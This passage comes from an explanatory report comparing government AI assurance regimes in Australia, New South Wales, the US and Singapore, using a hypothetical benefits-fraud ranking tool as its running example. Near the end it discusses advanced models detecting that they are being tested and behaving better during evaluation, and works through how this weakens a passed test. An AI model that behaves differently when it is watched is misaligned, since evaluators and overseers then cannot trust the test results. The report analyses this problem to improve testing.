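All these people can work for the agency that wants the system. The DTA receives a report on high-risk uses, but the policy does not let it decide whether they go ahead. Outsiders may also see less than they would in Canada, where departments publish their completed assessments. Australian agencies must publish a general statement about their use of AI and keep an internal register, but they can decide how much to reveal about a particular system. The guidance allows them to publish little or nothing if disclosure would significantly increase the risk of fraud, and a benefits department would probably rely on this exception.

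It is too early to know how well agencies comply. In January 2026 the Department of Social Services, which is responsible for much of Australia's welfare policy, still described its process for assessing uses of AI as "in development". Its target date was 1 December 2026, two weeks before the government's deadline, according to the department's *AI Transparency Statement* (2026).

### The benefits tool at the threshold

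The 2025 threshold assessment covers eight risks. The DTA dropped the pilot's question about influencing decisions, though influence on decisions is still one of the tests for whether the policy applies. The ratings below are invented, and use the consequence descriptions in the 2025 guidance and the matrix from the pilot.

| Risk | Why it might arise | Consequence | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
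| Less accessible services | Reviews delay payments for some claimants | Moderate | Possible | Medium |
| Unfair discrimination | Past investigations concentrated on certain groups | Moderate | Likely | Medium |
| Stereotyping | Caseworkers come to associate those groups with fraud | Minor | Possible | Medium |
| Harm to people, organisations or the environment | Honest claimants lose income, and some lose their homes | Major | Likely | High |
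| Privacy | The tool combines payroll, address and health records | Moderate | Unlikely | Medium |
| Security of sensitive data | Someone gains access to claimants' records | Moderate | Unlikely | Medium |
| Security of the AI system | A fault in the supplier's software exposes a few records | Minor | Unlikely | Low |
| Loss of public confidence | The press reports on wrongly stopped payments | Moderate | Possible | Medium |

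The highest rating becomes the overall rating, so the tool is high-risk because of one row. Any of the medium ratings would have triggered a full assessment, but only the high rating requires oversight by a board or senior executive, a report to the DTA and a yearly review.

That row is also open to argument, because the DTA's descriptions of harm become more serious and more widespread at the same time. Moderate harm means "noticeable negative effects on the public", major harm may cause lasting damage, and severe harm is profound and affects broad sections of the public. If 40 of the 20,000 claims each year ended in someone losing their home, the harm would be profound for those people but hardly widespread, so major seems the closest fit. An official who wanted to avoid the extra oversight could argue for moderate, which would reduce the overall rating to medium. The instruction to choose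 the higher rating when in doubt should prevent this, but only if the approving officer enforces it.

### Contestability and Robodebt

The guidance advises agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action that has a legal or significant effect on them. A recommendation to a human decision-maker counts as material influence, so the caseworker's involvement would not exempt the benefits tool. Agencies should give the notice before or at the time of the action and explain how to challenge the result.

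Claimants should also keep the rights of review they would have had without AI. In a merits review, a more senior official or the Administrative Review Tribunal considers whether the decision was correct or preferable. A claimant could use this review to ask for a mistake in their employer's payroll record to be corrected. Judicial review covers only whether the decision was lawful. The agency needs someone who can answer a court's or tribunal's questions about what the AI did, which would be difficult if the agency had bought a tool its staff did not understand.

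These are recommendations, and the DTA notes that they supplement existing administrative law. The DTA mentions Robodebt, the unlawful scheme in which the Australian government used automated income averaging to claim debts from welfare recipients, only in connection with future legislation. In response to recommendation 17.1 of the royal commission into the scheme, the Attorney-General's Department began work on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which was still under way when the DTA published its guidance in December 2025. The DTA therefore links Robodebt to contestability only through a planned change in the law, and does not present the questions on its form as a lesson from the scheme.

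### New South Wales takes ratings out of officials' hands

New South Wales has dealt more directly with the subjective ratings that were a problem in the federal pilot. According to Digital NSW, the state introduced its AI Assurance Framework in March 2022 and later renamed it the AI Assessment Framework. It has since redesigned the assessment with Data61, CSIRO's data science unit. Apolitical explains that officials' answers now determine both the risk level and the follow-up work, so an agency cannot decide for itself that no further work is needed.

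The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot is rated high-risk because it could collect sensitive information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would have to arrange privacy, cyber security and legal reviews, meet accessibility requirements and submit the project to the state's AI Review Committee for independent oversight. By contrast, a federal agency can rely on its own board or a senior executive to oversee a high-risk system.

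The new process could also cut assessment times from days to less than half an hour, according to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*. But automatic ratings still depend on the answers officials give. An official who doesn't realise that a postcode can stand in for ethnicity could report that a benefits tool makes no use of ethnicity, and the resulting risk level might be too low.

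## United States federal rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies in the United States ask whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. If it is, the use is "high-impact", and the agency must follow seven minimum practices or stop using the AI. Canadian departments instead score the system, and Australian officials rate a series of risks.

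The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, set the rules for high-impact AI on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum with separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety. Much of the older structure remains, including a chief AI officer in every agency, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. OMB also wants agencies to adopt AI faster and cut bureaucracy.

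### Which uses count

The memorandum's full text is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). An effect counts if it is "legal, material, binding, or significant" and concerns any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
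- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

OMB presumes that 15 kinds of AI use are high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, screening job applicants, and controlling vehicles or robots that could seriously injure someone. The list also includes detecting fraud against government services, so an American agency running the benefits ranking tool would have to treat it as high-impact unless an official made a case against doing so.

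That official would probably argue that the caseworker's review, not the ranking, is the principal basis for stopping a payment. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, although a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees it. This use is better read as high-impact, because the ranking determines who faces a review, and a review can itself cost a claimant money.

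To rebut the presumption, the official must send a written decision to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule it at any time. OMB sees the document only if it asks. The agency must publish a summary with its reasons, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the decision.

The memorandum does not cover national security systems or software that only follows rules written by people, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

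### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks. An agency without access to the model can query it and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data. |
| Impact assessment | Complete one before deployment and update it periodically. |
| Monitoring | Look for adverse effects, and for changes in the system, its data or its surroundings. |
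| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output of the particular system and act on it. |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe where practicable. |
| Remedies | Give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say. |

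The qualifications give agencies wide discretion, particularly on appeals. An agency could decide that an appeal was not "appropriate" for someone whose claim the tool had flagged, since the flag is only a reason for review. None of the seven practices requires the agency to tell claimants about the tool, so a claimant might not know there was an AI-assisted decision to appeal.

OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant could not win a case simply by showing that the agency had skipped a test. She would keep any rights she had under other laws.

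### What the impact assessment contains and who reviews it

The assessment must include at least seven items:

1. The AI's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process. For the benefits tool, this might be the amount of fraud caseworkers find per hour with and without the ranking.
2. The quality of the data and the model's suitability for the task. Where relevant, the agency must describe what the data contain about groups protected by discrimination law.
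3. Potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and plans to reduce any harm. The agency also has to consider the effects of not using AI, such as fraud that would go undetected.
4. A schedule for reassessment, and procedures for repeating the assessment after a significant change.
5. Costs and expected savings.
6. The results of an independent review.
7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

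The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must have had no part in developing the AI. The reviewer looks for concerns and gaps in the assessment. The comments go into the file and to the person accepting the risk, who can sign despite them. OMB encourages agencies to have the risk accepted by whoever is accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. In the benefits case, the official under pressure to find more fraud could be the one who accepts the risk to honest claimants.

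The assessment has no scale for severity or likelihood. This avoids the odd results of MITRE's matrix and Canada's scoring rule, but one agency could call 40 evictions a year "significant" and another could call the same number "manageable" without either breaking a rule. An agency must stop using high-impact AI if it cannot properly mitigate the risks, but it decides for itself what counts as proper mitigation. The agency does not have to publish the assessment.

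### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply. This is a stronger sanction than anything in the UK guidance, but each agency decides for itself whether it has complied.

A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency publishes a summary. The National Archives planned to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

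Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Canada is stricter about pilots, because its directive covers them as soon as their results contribute to real decisions.

### What happened at the deadline

Agencies had to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found about 20 of them around that time. FedScoop also found in OMB's data that agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 70% more than the year before.

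When the April deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. The answers and the agencies' inventories, as described in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, show very different levels of progress:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
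| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Had retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
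| Energy | Had reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

On a strict reading of the rules, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency should have switched off their non-compliant systems unless they had waivers. Reclassification may have been right in some cases. For example, the Energy Department's two uses were general Microsoft Copilot tools, which are not obviously used to make decisions about people's rights.

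Waivers were rare. The Energy Department had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department did not classify the tool as high-impact, so the tool apparently did not need a waiver. Agencies can also avoid the practices by reclassifying a system or calling it a pilot, so the small number of waivers does not necessarily mean that they found the practices manageable.

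A completed inventory is also limited evidence of safe use. For example, an agency's report that it has trained its operators does not show whether they understand the system. Staffing could also be an obstacle to human oversight. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports this view from an IT official at the Department of Agriculture. If other agencies have the same problem, much of the human oversight they report may not happen in practice.

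### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has more than 50 high-impact uses, many of them in immigration and law enforcement. It was in a partial government shutdown for part of the spring and published its updated AI inventory in late July, almost four months after the deadline. By then it had filled in most of the risk management fields, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that are hard to explain.

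Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and deleted the risk management information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that once DHS decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". DHS did justify a similar downgrade of a visa database, saying that officers used it only as an advanced search tool. According to FedScoop, DHS had already used this designation heavily in its January inventory.

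Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's entries on safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". The status change would be a legitimate use of the pilot exemption if ICE had reduced the tool's scale and set an end date, but ICE gave no justification in the inventory.

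One tool that ICE retired resembles the benefits tool. The "Hurricane Score," which ICE had used since February 2019, rated non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were in progress. It is unclear whether ICE retired it because of the new rules or because, as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed, it had not helped.

At least one change made the inventory more informative. DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but claimed that an appeals process was "not applicable". Bowman disagreed, because a screening error could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

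Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded in October that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

### A fraud detector that managers did not count

The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses in its first inventory, published in March 2026. In September its inspector general, an internal watchdog, described a pilot, missing from the inventory, to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot, and announced in July that it was expanding the work.

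The SBA's inspector general thought the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact AI. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers said it did not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general also found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The SBA accepted all six resulting recommendations.

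The disagreement resembles the one the benefits tool would provoke, and it suggests that the presumption can fail in practice. An official who does not think a use is high-impact may never write the document that would alert the chief AI officer. If the SBA's tool had been classified as high-impact, the pilot exemption might still have excused it from the minimum practices, although an expanding project is harder to describe as limited.

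Agencies are also getting advice that narrows the high-impact category. OMB's list includes screening people for federal jobs, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting applicant evaluation was probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office may think such tools only assist a human recruiter. If that is enough to exclude them, much the same argument could be made about a caseworker using the benefits tool.

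### Later changes to the rules

No later order appears to have replaced M-25-21, and the SBA's inspector general was still applying OMB's requirements in September 2026. OMB has added rules for buying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts require compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles". This memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It would not affect a benefits tool that ranked claims without a language model.

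The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, thinks OMB should provide more guidance on privacy. Experts consulted by GAO identified ten challenges in protecting privacy when agencies use AI, and OMB's guidance fully addressed only two as of January 2026, according to HSToday's *Gaps in Federal AI Privacy Guidance Prompt Call for OMB Action*.

### GAO's framework for auditors

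GAO published its own framework for examining AI, *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities*, in 2021. It developed the framework after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profits. OMB's memorandum sets requirements for agencies, and GAO's framework helps auditors check whether agencies have met them. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the INTOSAI Journal, a publication for public-sector auditors, calls the framework a "blueprint" for audits. Organisations can also use it to prepare for an audit.

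The framework has four headings. Under each, GAO lists key practices, with questions to ask and procedures for auditors and outside assessors. Adapted to the benefits tool, some of the questions might be:

| Heading | What it covers | Questions for the department |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Goals, responsibilities and oversight | What should the tool achieve? Who answers for it, and whom did the department consult? |
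| Data | Quality, reliability and representativeness | Where did the records of past investigations come from? Who checked them for errors and missing groups? |
| Performance | Whether results serve the programme's objectives | Why did the department choose these measures of success? Do error rates differ between groups of claimants? |
| Monitoring | Reliability and relevance over time | What change in the error rate would lead the department to switch the tool off? Does it still need the tool? |

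An auditor would want evidence for each answer. If the department said it had checked its data, for example, the auditor could ask for the results and test a sample of records. The framework has no overall score, so the auditor still has to judge how much a missing check matters.

GAO has used the framework in its own work. Its chief data scientist, Ariga (2023), presented it to a Senate committee, and GAO later drew on the framework's key practices in testimony about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The best example of what the framework can reveal is GAO's audit of DHS's use of AI for cyber security. GAO found that one of the two uses in the department's inventory was not AI, and that DHS had not ensured that the system's data were reliable for the use GAO assessed in detail.

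Someone who read only the inventory would probably have missed both problems. But GAO can only recommend changes, and the audit covered very few systems. With thousands of federal uses of AI, most will never get this kind of scrutiny.

### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The White House has also asked leading AI companies to bring in auditors. In September 2026 it announced a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which initially had no deadlines. On 3 December it published the dates that the companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

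| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

These commitments are separate from M-25-21 and apply to the companies' models, not the government's use of them. If a supplier built the benefits tool on one of these models, the model could pass a safety audit even while the tool was flagging the wrong claimants.

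The published dates include a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for finishing an audit. It is unclear whether the auditors will test models or only review procedures, how much access they will get, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

The companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so a company could be agreeing the scope of an audit while it is still writing the standards the auditor needs as criteria. The standards are also internal. Unless the government or another outside body sets additional requirements, an auditor could end up checking whether a company follows its own rules.

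An "external" auditor must come from outside the company but need not be independent of it. The companies will hire and presumably pay their auditors, and the commitments contain no published rule against choosing a firm that already sells them other services. There is also no established profession of AI auditors to hire from, a problem that Britain's consortium is only beginning to address.

The companies could still appoint demanding auditors, give them full access and publish their findings. Dated public commitments from six competitors make it easier to notice if one of them does not follow through. But the accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company would not break the law by missing a deadline or ignoring its auditor.

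## Singapore's AI Verify: principles checked by tests

An organisation that uses AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary assurance framework, fills in a checklist under 11 principles and supports a few of its answers with software tests. Singapore publishes the checklist and open-source software for the tests. American agencies must also test their high-impact systems, but OMB lets them choose the method.

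The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched AI Verify in May 2022 and now publishes it with a non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The first version covered only "traditional" AI, which mostly classifies things or makes predictions. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* web page, the May 2025 update added generative AI, which produces text or images. Developers, compliance teams and outside auditors can use the framework, so assessors may be checking their own employer's work.

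### From a principle to a piece of evidence

Each principle has one or more desired outcomes, each outcome has processes that should achieve it, and each process has a type of evidence. Under reproducibility, for example, one outcome is that the organisation can trace the data behind a decision. The process is to log the data that trained the model and the data behind each result, and the evidence is internal documentation. The assessor marks every process "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add an explanation. The checklist has no overall score or pass mark.

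The full document, also called the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, contains 112 processes, of which only five are technical tests.

| Principle | Processes | Technical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 13 | None |
| Explainability | 2 | How much each input contributes to the results (traditional AI) |
| Reproducibility | 12 | None |
| Safety | 17 | Invented or harmful output (generative AI) |
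| Security | 14 | None |
| Robustness | 10 | Performance when the input contains noise or errors (both kinds) |
| Fairness | 11 | Error rates by group (traditional AI); harmful output about people or groups (generative AI) |
| Data governance | 6 | None |
| Accountability | 16 | None |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | None |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 2 | None |

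If the benefits tool ranks claims with an ordinary predictive model, three of the five tests apply to it. The department would upload the model and some data to the AI Verify toolkit, which examines the model as a black box (AI Verify Foundation, *How it works*). The hiring software company X0PA used AI Verify with a similar model, one that predicts which candidates will be shortlisted (AI Verify Foundation, *Minimising Biases in Hiring*).

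The system's owner chooses which error rate the fairness test compares between groups. The framework lists ten possible measures for models that sort cases into categories, and the same model can pass on one and fail on another. Suppose the department receives 10,000 claims from each of two regions, with 1,000 fraudulent claims in the first and 200 in the second. In both regions, the tool flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. The tool passes a comparison of false positive rates, because honest claimants are equally likely to be flagged in either region. But 36% of the flags in the first region are wrong (450 of 1,250), against 75% in the second (490 of 650), so the tool fails a comparison of false discovery rates.

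The department could choose the measure that made the tool look better, but AI Verify requires it to record how it made the choice and, where feasible, to consult affected communities about what fairness should mean.

### Accountability on paper, explainability partly by test

All 16 accountability processes rely on documents. The benefits department might show an assessor its AI policy, a list of who is responsible for what, its supplier contracts, a plan for handling incidents, an audit trail linking each result to a version of the model, and a manual for switching the tool off.

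The AI Verify Foundation defines accountability as internal management oversight, which is narrower than MITRE's definition. It mentions redress for people outside the organisation only briefly, as "mechanisms for recourse" in the process on AI policy and as something to offer "if feasible" under fairness. A department could probably satisfy most of the accountability section with documents that no claimant would see.

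AI Verify assesses explainability with one test and one document check. The test, which applies only to traditional AI, calculates how much each input contributes to the model's results. It might show that a recent change of address influences the ranking more than a mismatch in reported income. The document check requires an organisation that chooses a less explainable model to record its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs.

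Under the separate principle of transparency, the organisation should tell claimants which factors led to a decision and that an automated system made some or all of it. The assessor checks this by reading correspondence. No test establishes whether claimants can understand the letters, or whether the factors listed are the ones the software identified.

If the department rebuilt its tool with a large language model, the explainability test would no longer apply. The foundation acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain how a black-box model produced a particular output, and suggests relying on accountability and clear communication in such cases. This is realistic, but it means the systems that are hardest to explain get the least technical scrutiny of their explainability.

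### Why seven principles have no test

Accountability and data governance depend mostly on how an organisation behaves, and testing a model with software cannot show who would be responsible for a mistake. Transparency depends largely on what the organisation tells people. Effects on jobs or the environment also arise largely outside the model.

These reasons apply less well to security and reproducibility. AI Verify calls for security tests and for checks on whether the same input repeatedly gives a consistent result, but organisations can use their own records as evidence. An assessor could also test human oversight by inserting obviously wrong flags into caseworkers' queues and counting how many the caseworkers reject. The framework calls only for documents that define the human role and record when people override the system.

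### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The toolkit tests a model, but people usually use a complete application, which may also include a company's files, search software and filters. Between February and May 2025, IMDA and the foundation paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to learn how to test whole applications.

The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). Twelve applications were for staff and five for customers or the public. Most of the applications summarised documents, answered questions using an organisation's own files or extracted data, and many did all three. Ten supported conversations over several turns, and three used AI to direct a chain of actions. Testers mostly ran a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours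 of work.

The pilot provides good evidence about how firms test AI applications but very little about how well the applications performed, because IMDA and the foundation did not ask for access to the test results.

**A hospital's report summaries.** Changi General Hospital used a language model to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommend follow-up for each patient. The consulting company SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports for which specialists had supplied the correct answers, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes:

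1. SoftServe compared eight facts from each summary, such as the number and size of polyps, with the specialists' answers.
2. It compared the recommendation with the one the specialists gave.
3. It looked for contradictions. A patient with no adenomas, for example, cannot have a largest adenoma. It also checked whether the recommendation followed from the extracted facts under the American guidelines that the hospital uses.

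The guidelines are a set of rules, so SoftServe could write them as ordinary code instead of using another AI model to grade the answers. SoftServe found that the application sometimes reached the right recommendation from wrong facts. A tester who looked only at the recommendations would have marked those cases correct, although the same mistake could lead to bad advice for another patient. The code left out some unusual cases, and the foundation accepts that 100 reports cannot capture the variety of real ones.

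Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells software that scores candidates' answers to an employer's three most important questions. The testing firm Fairly AI created fictional candidates of different sexes and races and gave them identical answers. It then divided each group's rate of favourable results by that of the most successful group to get an impact ratio. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025), a ratio of at least 80% counted as a pass. Fairly AI ran the test repeatedly because the model's scores varied.

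This method is good at detecting whether a candidate's sex or race directly changes the score. But 80% seems a generous threshold when the answers are identical, since any consistent gap must come from the demographic details. Testing with identical answers also misses indirect bias, because real candidates from different backgrounds may phrase equally good answers differently, and the software might prefer one style.

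The benefits tool could likewise pass a test that changed only a claimant's disability status, but flag disabled people more often because of a proxy such as a recent change of address.

Fairly AI also tested the scores by checking that good answers scored above the average and bad ones below it. This is a weak test, because the software could pass even if it scored an excellent answer only slightly higher than a poor one.

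### Choosing the tests and the grader

Many participants found it harder to decide what to test than to run the tests. Some started with a long list of risks and narrowed it down, which makes the choice easier to justify to a regulator. Others first asked what mattered most to the organisation and the people affected. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster, though organisations might have to defend their choices later.

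The choice of measure is just as important. A test of "faithfulness" could check that the source document supports everything in a summary, or only that nothing in the summary contradicts the source. An invented detail could fail the first test but pass the second. An average score can also hide an error in the one fact that matters, such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report.

Testers used AI models as graders for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the foundation's table and text disagree). A grader scores the application's answers against written instructions, so testers can assess thousands of answers for qualities such as tone or completeness, which simple rules can't measure. But the results depend heavily on the instructions, and the grader's reasoning can be hard to check. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warns that a grader may also be biased if it shares an underlying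 model with the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

Most testers had experts mark some of the answers and compared their judgements with the grader's. Overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. If 5 of 100 answers are dangerous and the grader approves all 100, it agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses every failure. Testers should therefore report how many of the bad answers the grader caught. When a rule can settle the question, as in the hospital case, ordinary code is cheaper and easier to inspect.

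### The sandbox, the starter kit and agents

The pilot became a permanent sandbox on 7 July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation allows up to three months for testing and does not offer regulatory approval. The programme had covered 30 applications by May 2026, according to the foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). These are apparently the pilot's 17 and 13 new ones. The new applications include a hiring agent and a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance.

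Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their methods and difficulties, but the results normally remain confidential to the tester and the client. Other testers can learn from the methods, but a patient or job applicant cannot find out whether a particular application did well in its tests. The sandbox therefore provides little of the communication that assurance is supposed to include.

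In May 2026 Singapore also announced an accreditation programme for testing firms, whereas Britain is starting with individual assessors. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the expected opening date. Accreditation will be free and last 12 months. The foundation warns that accreditation will not guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system.

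IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, published in January 2026, provides guidance for these tests. It covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. Testers identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, test the whole application and then its components, and decide whether the results are good enough. For bias, IMDA recommends both comparing actual results across groups and changing selected details about a person. Comparing groups could reveal the indirect bias that is hidden when interview answers are identical.

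The starter kit, like the UK guidance, has no universal pass mark, so each organisation sets its own threshold. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI (Enterprise Singapore, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, 2026). The standard could at least make the testing methods more consistent.

The starter kit leaves AI agents to future work. Agents take actions, so they can reach a correct final answer after a harmful step, such as opening a file without permission. According to the pilot report, testing intermediate steps is necessary for agents but only sometimes necessary for other applications.

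Singapore launched separate governance guidance, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, in January 2026 and updated it in May with contributions from more than 50 organisations, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands AI deployment efforts with OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and industry partners* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that a trial begun in August 2025 with Google showed agents' promise for automating public services but also found risks in oversight, cyber security and privacy.

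### Is this impact analysis?

AI Verify covers impact analysis mainly by having an assessor look for documents. Under the safety principle, organisations should assess how likely and severe harm would be, how extensively it would affect people, and how far humans are involved. Under other processes, they should give their reasons for accepting residual risk, compare the system with alternatives that do not use AI, and assess its effects on health, work and the environment.

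The list is reasonable, but it has no severity scale and no rule linking the findings to the rest of the checklist. In Canada, a higher impact level means more safeguards, whereas in Singapore a department could record that its tool might cause 40 people a year to lose their homes and still have the same checklist as a company that recommends films.

IMDA says testers should choose tests according to the risks of each use. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* gives similar advice. In the pilot, for example, testers of a Malaysian customer service chatbot looked for content that might offend local religious and racial sensitivities, which a general safety test could easily miss. The sandbox also suggests considering effects on people's health and finances, unfair treatment and a lack of recourse.

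This is a sensible way to choose tests, but it works as impact analysis only if someone has properly examined the people affected. In the pilot, each deployer decided which risks mattered most. The foundation counted 15 applications for which inaccuracy was one of those risks and 5 for which unfair bias was. Those priorities may be right for tools that mostly summarise documents. A benefits department with the same priorities might test how much fraud its tool finds and never measure how long honest claimants go without money.

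### What a passed test is worth

Detecting rare failures takes far more tests than people tend to expect. If a failure occurs in 0.01% of responses, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing it at least once. In the pilot report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that this takes about 10,000 prompts, but that many would give only a 63% chance.

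Another problem, which more prompts cannot solve, is that recent AI models often detect that they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

Suppose a tester thinks an application is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that safe applications pass the test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time. A pass should then raise the tester's confidence that the application is safe from 50% to about 83%. Now suppose that unsafe applications detect the test half the time and always pass when they do. They would pass 60% of the time, and a pass would raise the tester's confidence to only about 61%.

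Even when a model can recognise a test, a failed result keeps most of its value, because it still shows that the model can behave badly. Recognition is also mostly a problem in tests of advanced models, particularly tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour. An ordinary model that ranks benefit claims has no way to recognise a test.

When testing applications that use advanced models, testers can use real historical cases to make it harder for the model to recognise the test, and can compare the results with the application's behaviour after launch. None of the pilot's testers could use live production data. AI Verify calls for monitoring once a system is in use, but the assessor has to rely on the organisation's own records of the results.

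## How assurance frameworks compare with risk management standards

Most government departments kept risk registers long before they used AI. A register lists what might go wrong, how bad it would be and who is dealing with it. Several international standards describe how to do this well, and MITRE built its assurance process partly from them. A benefits department that already followed one of these standards could reasonably ask what an assurance framework would add.

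### What each standard is for

Each of the seven standards below is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires an organisation to follow it.

ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the most general of these standards. It provides principles and a process for managing any kind of risk in any organisation. ISO (2018) rules out certification against it, although auditors may compare an organisation's practices with it. In 2017 the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which then coordinated the world's accreditation bodies, decided against accredited certification to the previous edition. IAF's *Certification to ISO 31000:2009* (2017) describes any such certification as a misuse of the standard. Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a supplier that advertises an ISO 31000 certificate for its risk management.

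ISO/IEC 23894 applies the same approach to AI. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes it jointly with ISO, describes it as guidance for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI (IEC, 2023). It is not certifiable either, according to TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of standards.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, and organisations can be certified against it. Among other requirements, an organisation must assess its AI risks and the possible consequences for individuals and society. ISO/IEC 42006 governs the bodies that issue certificates.

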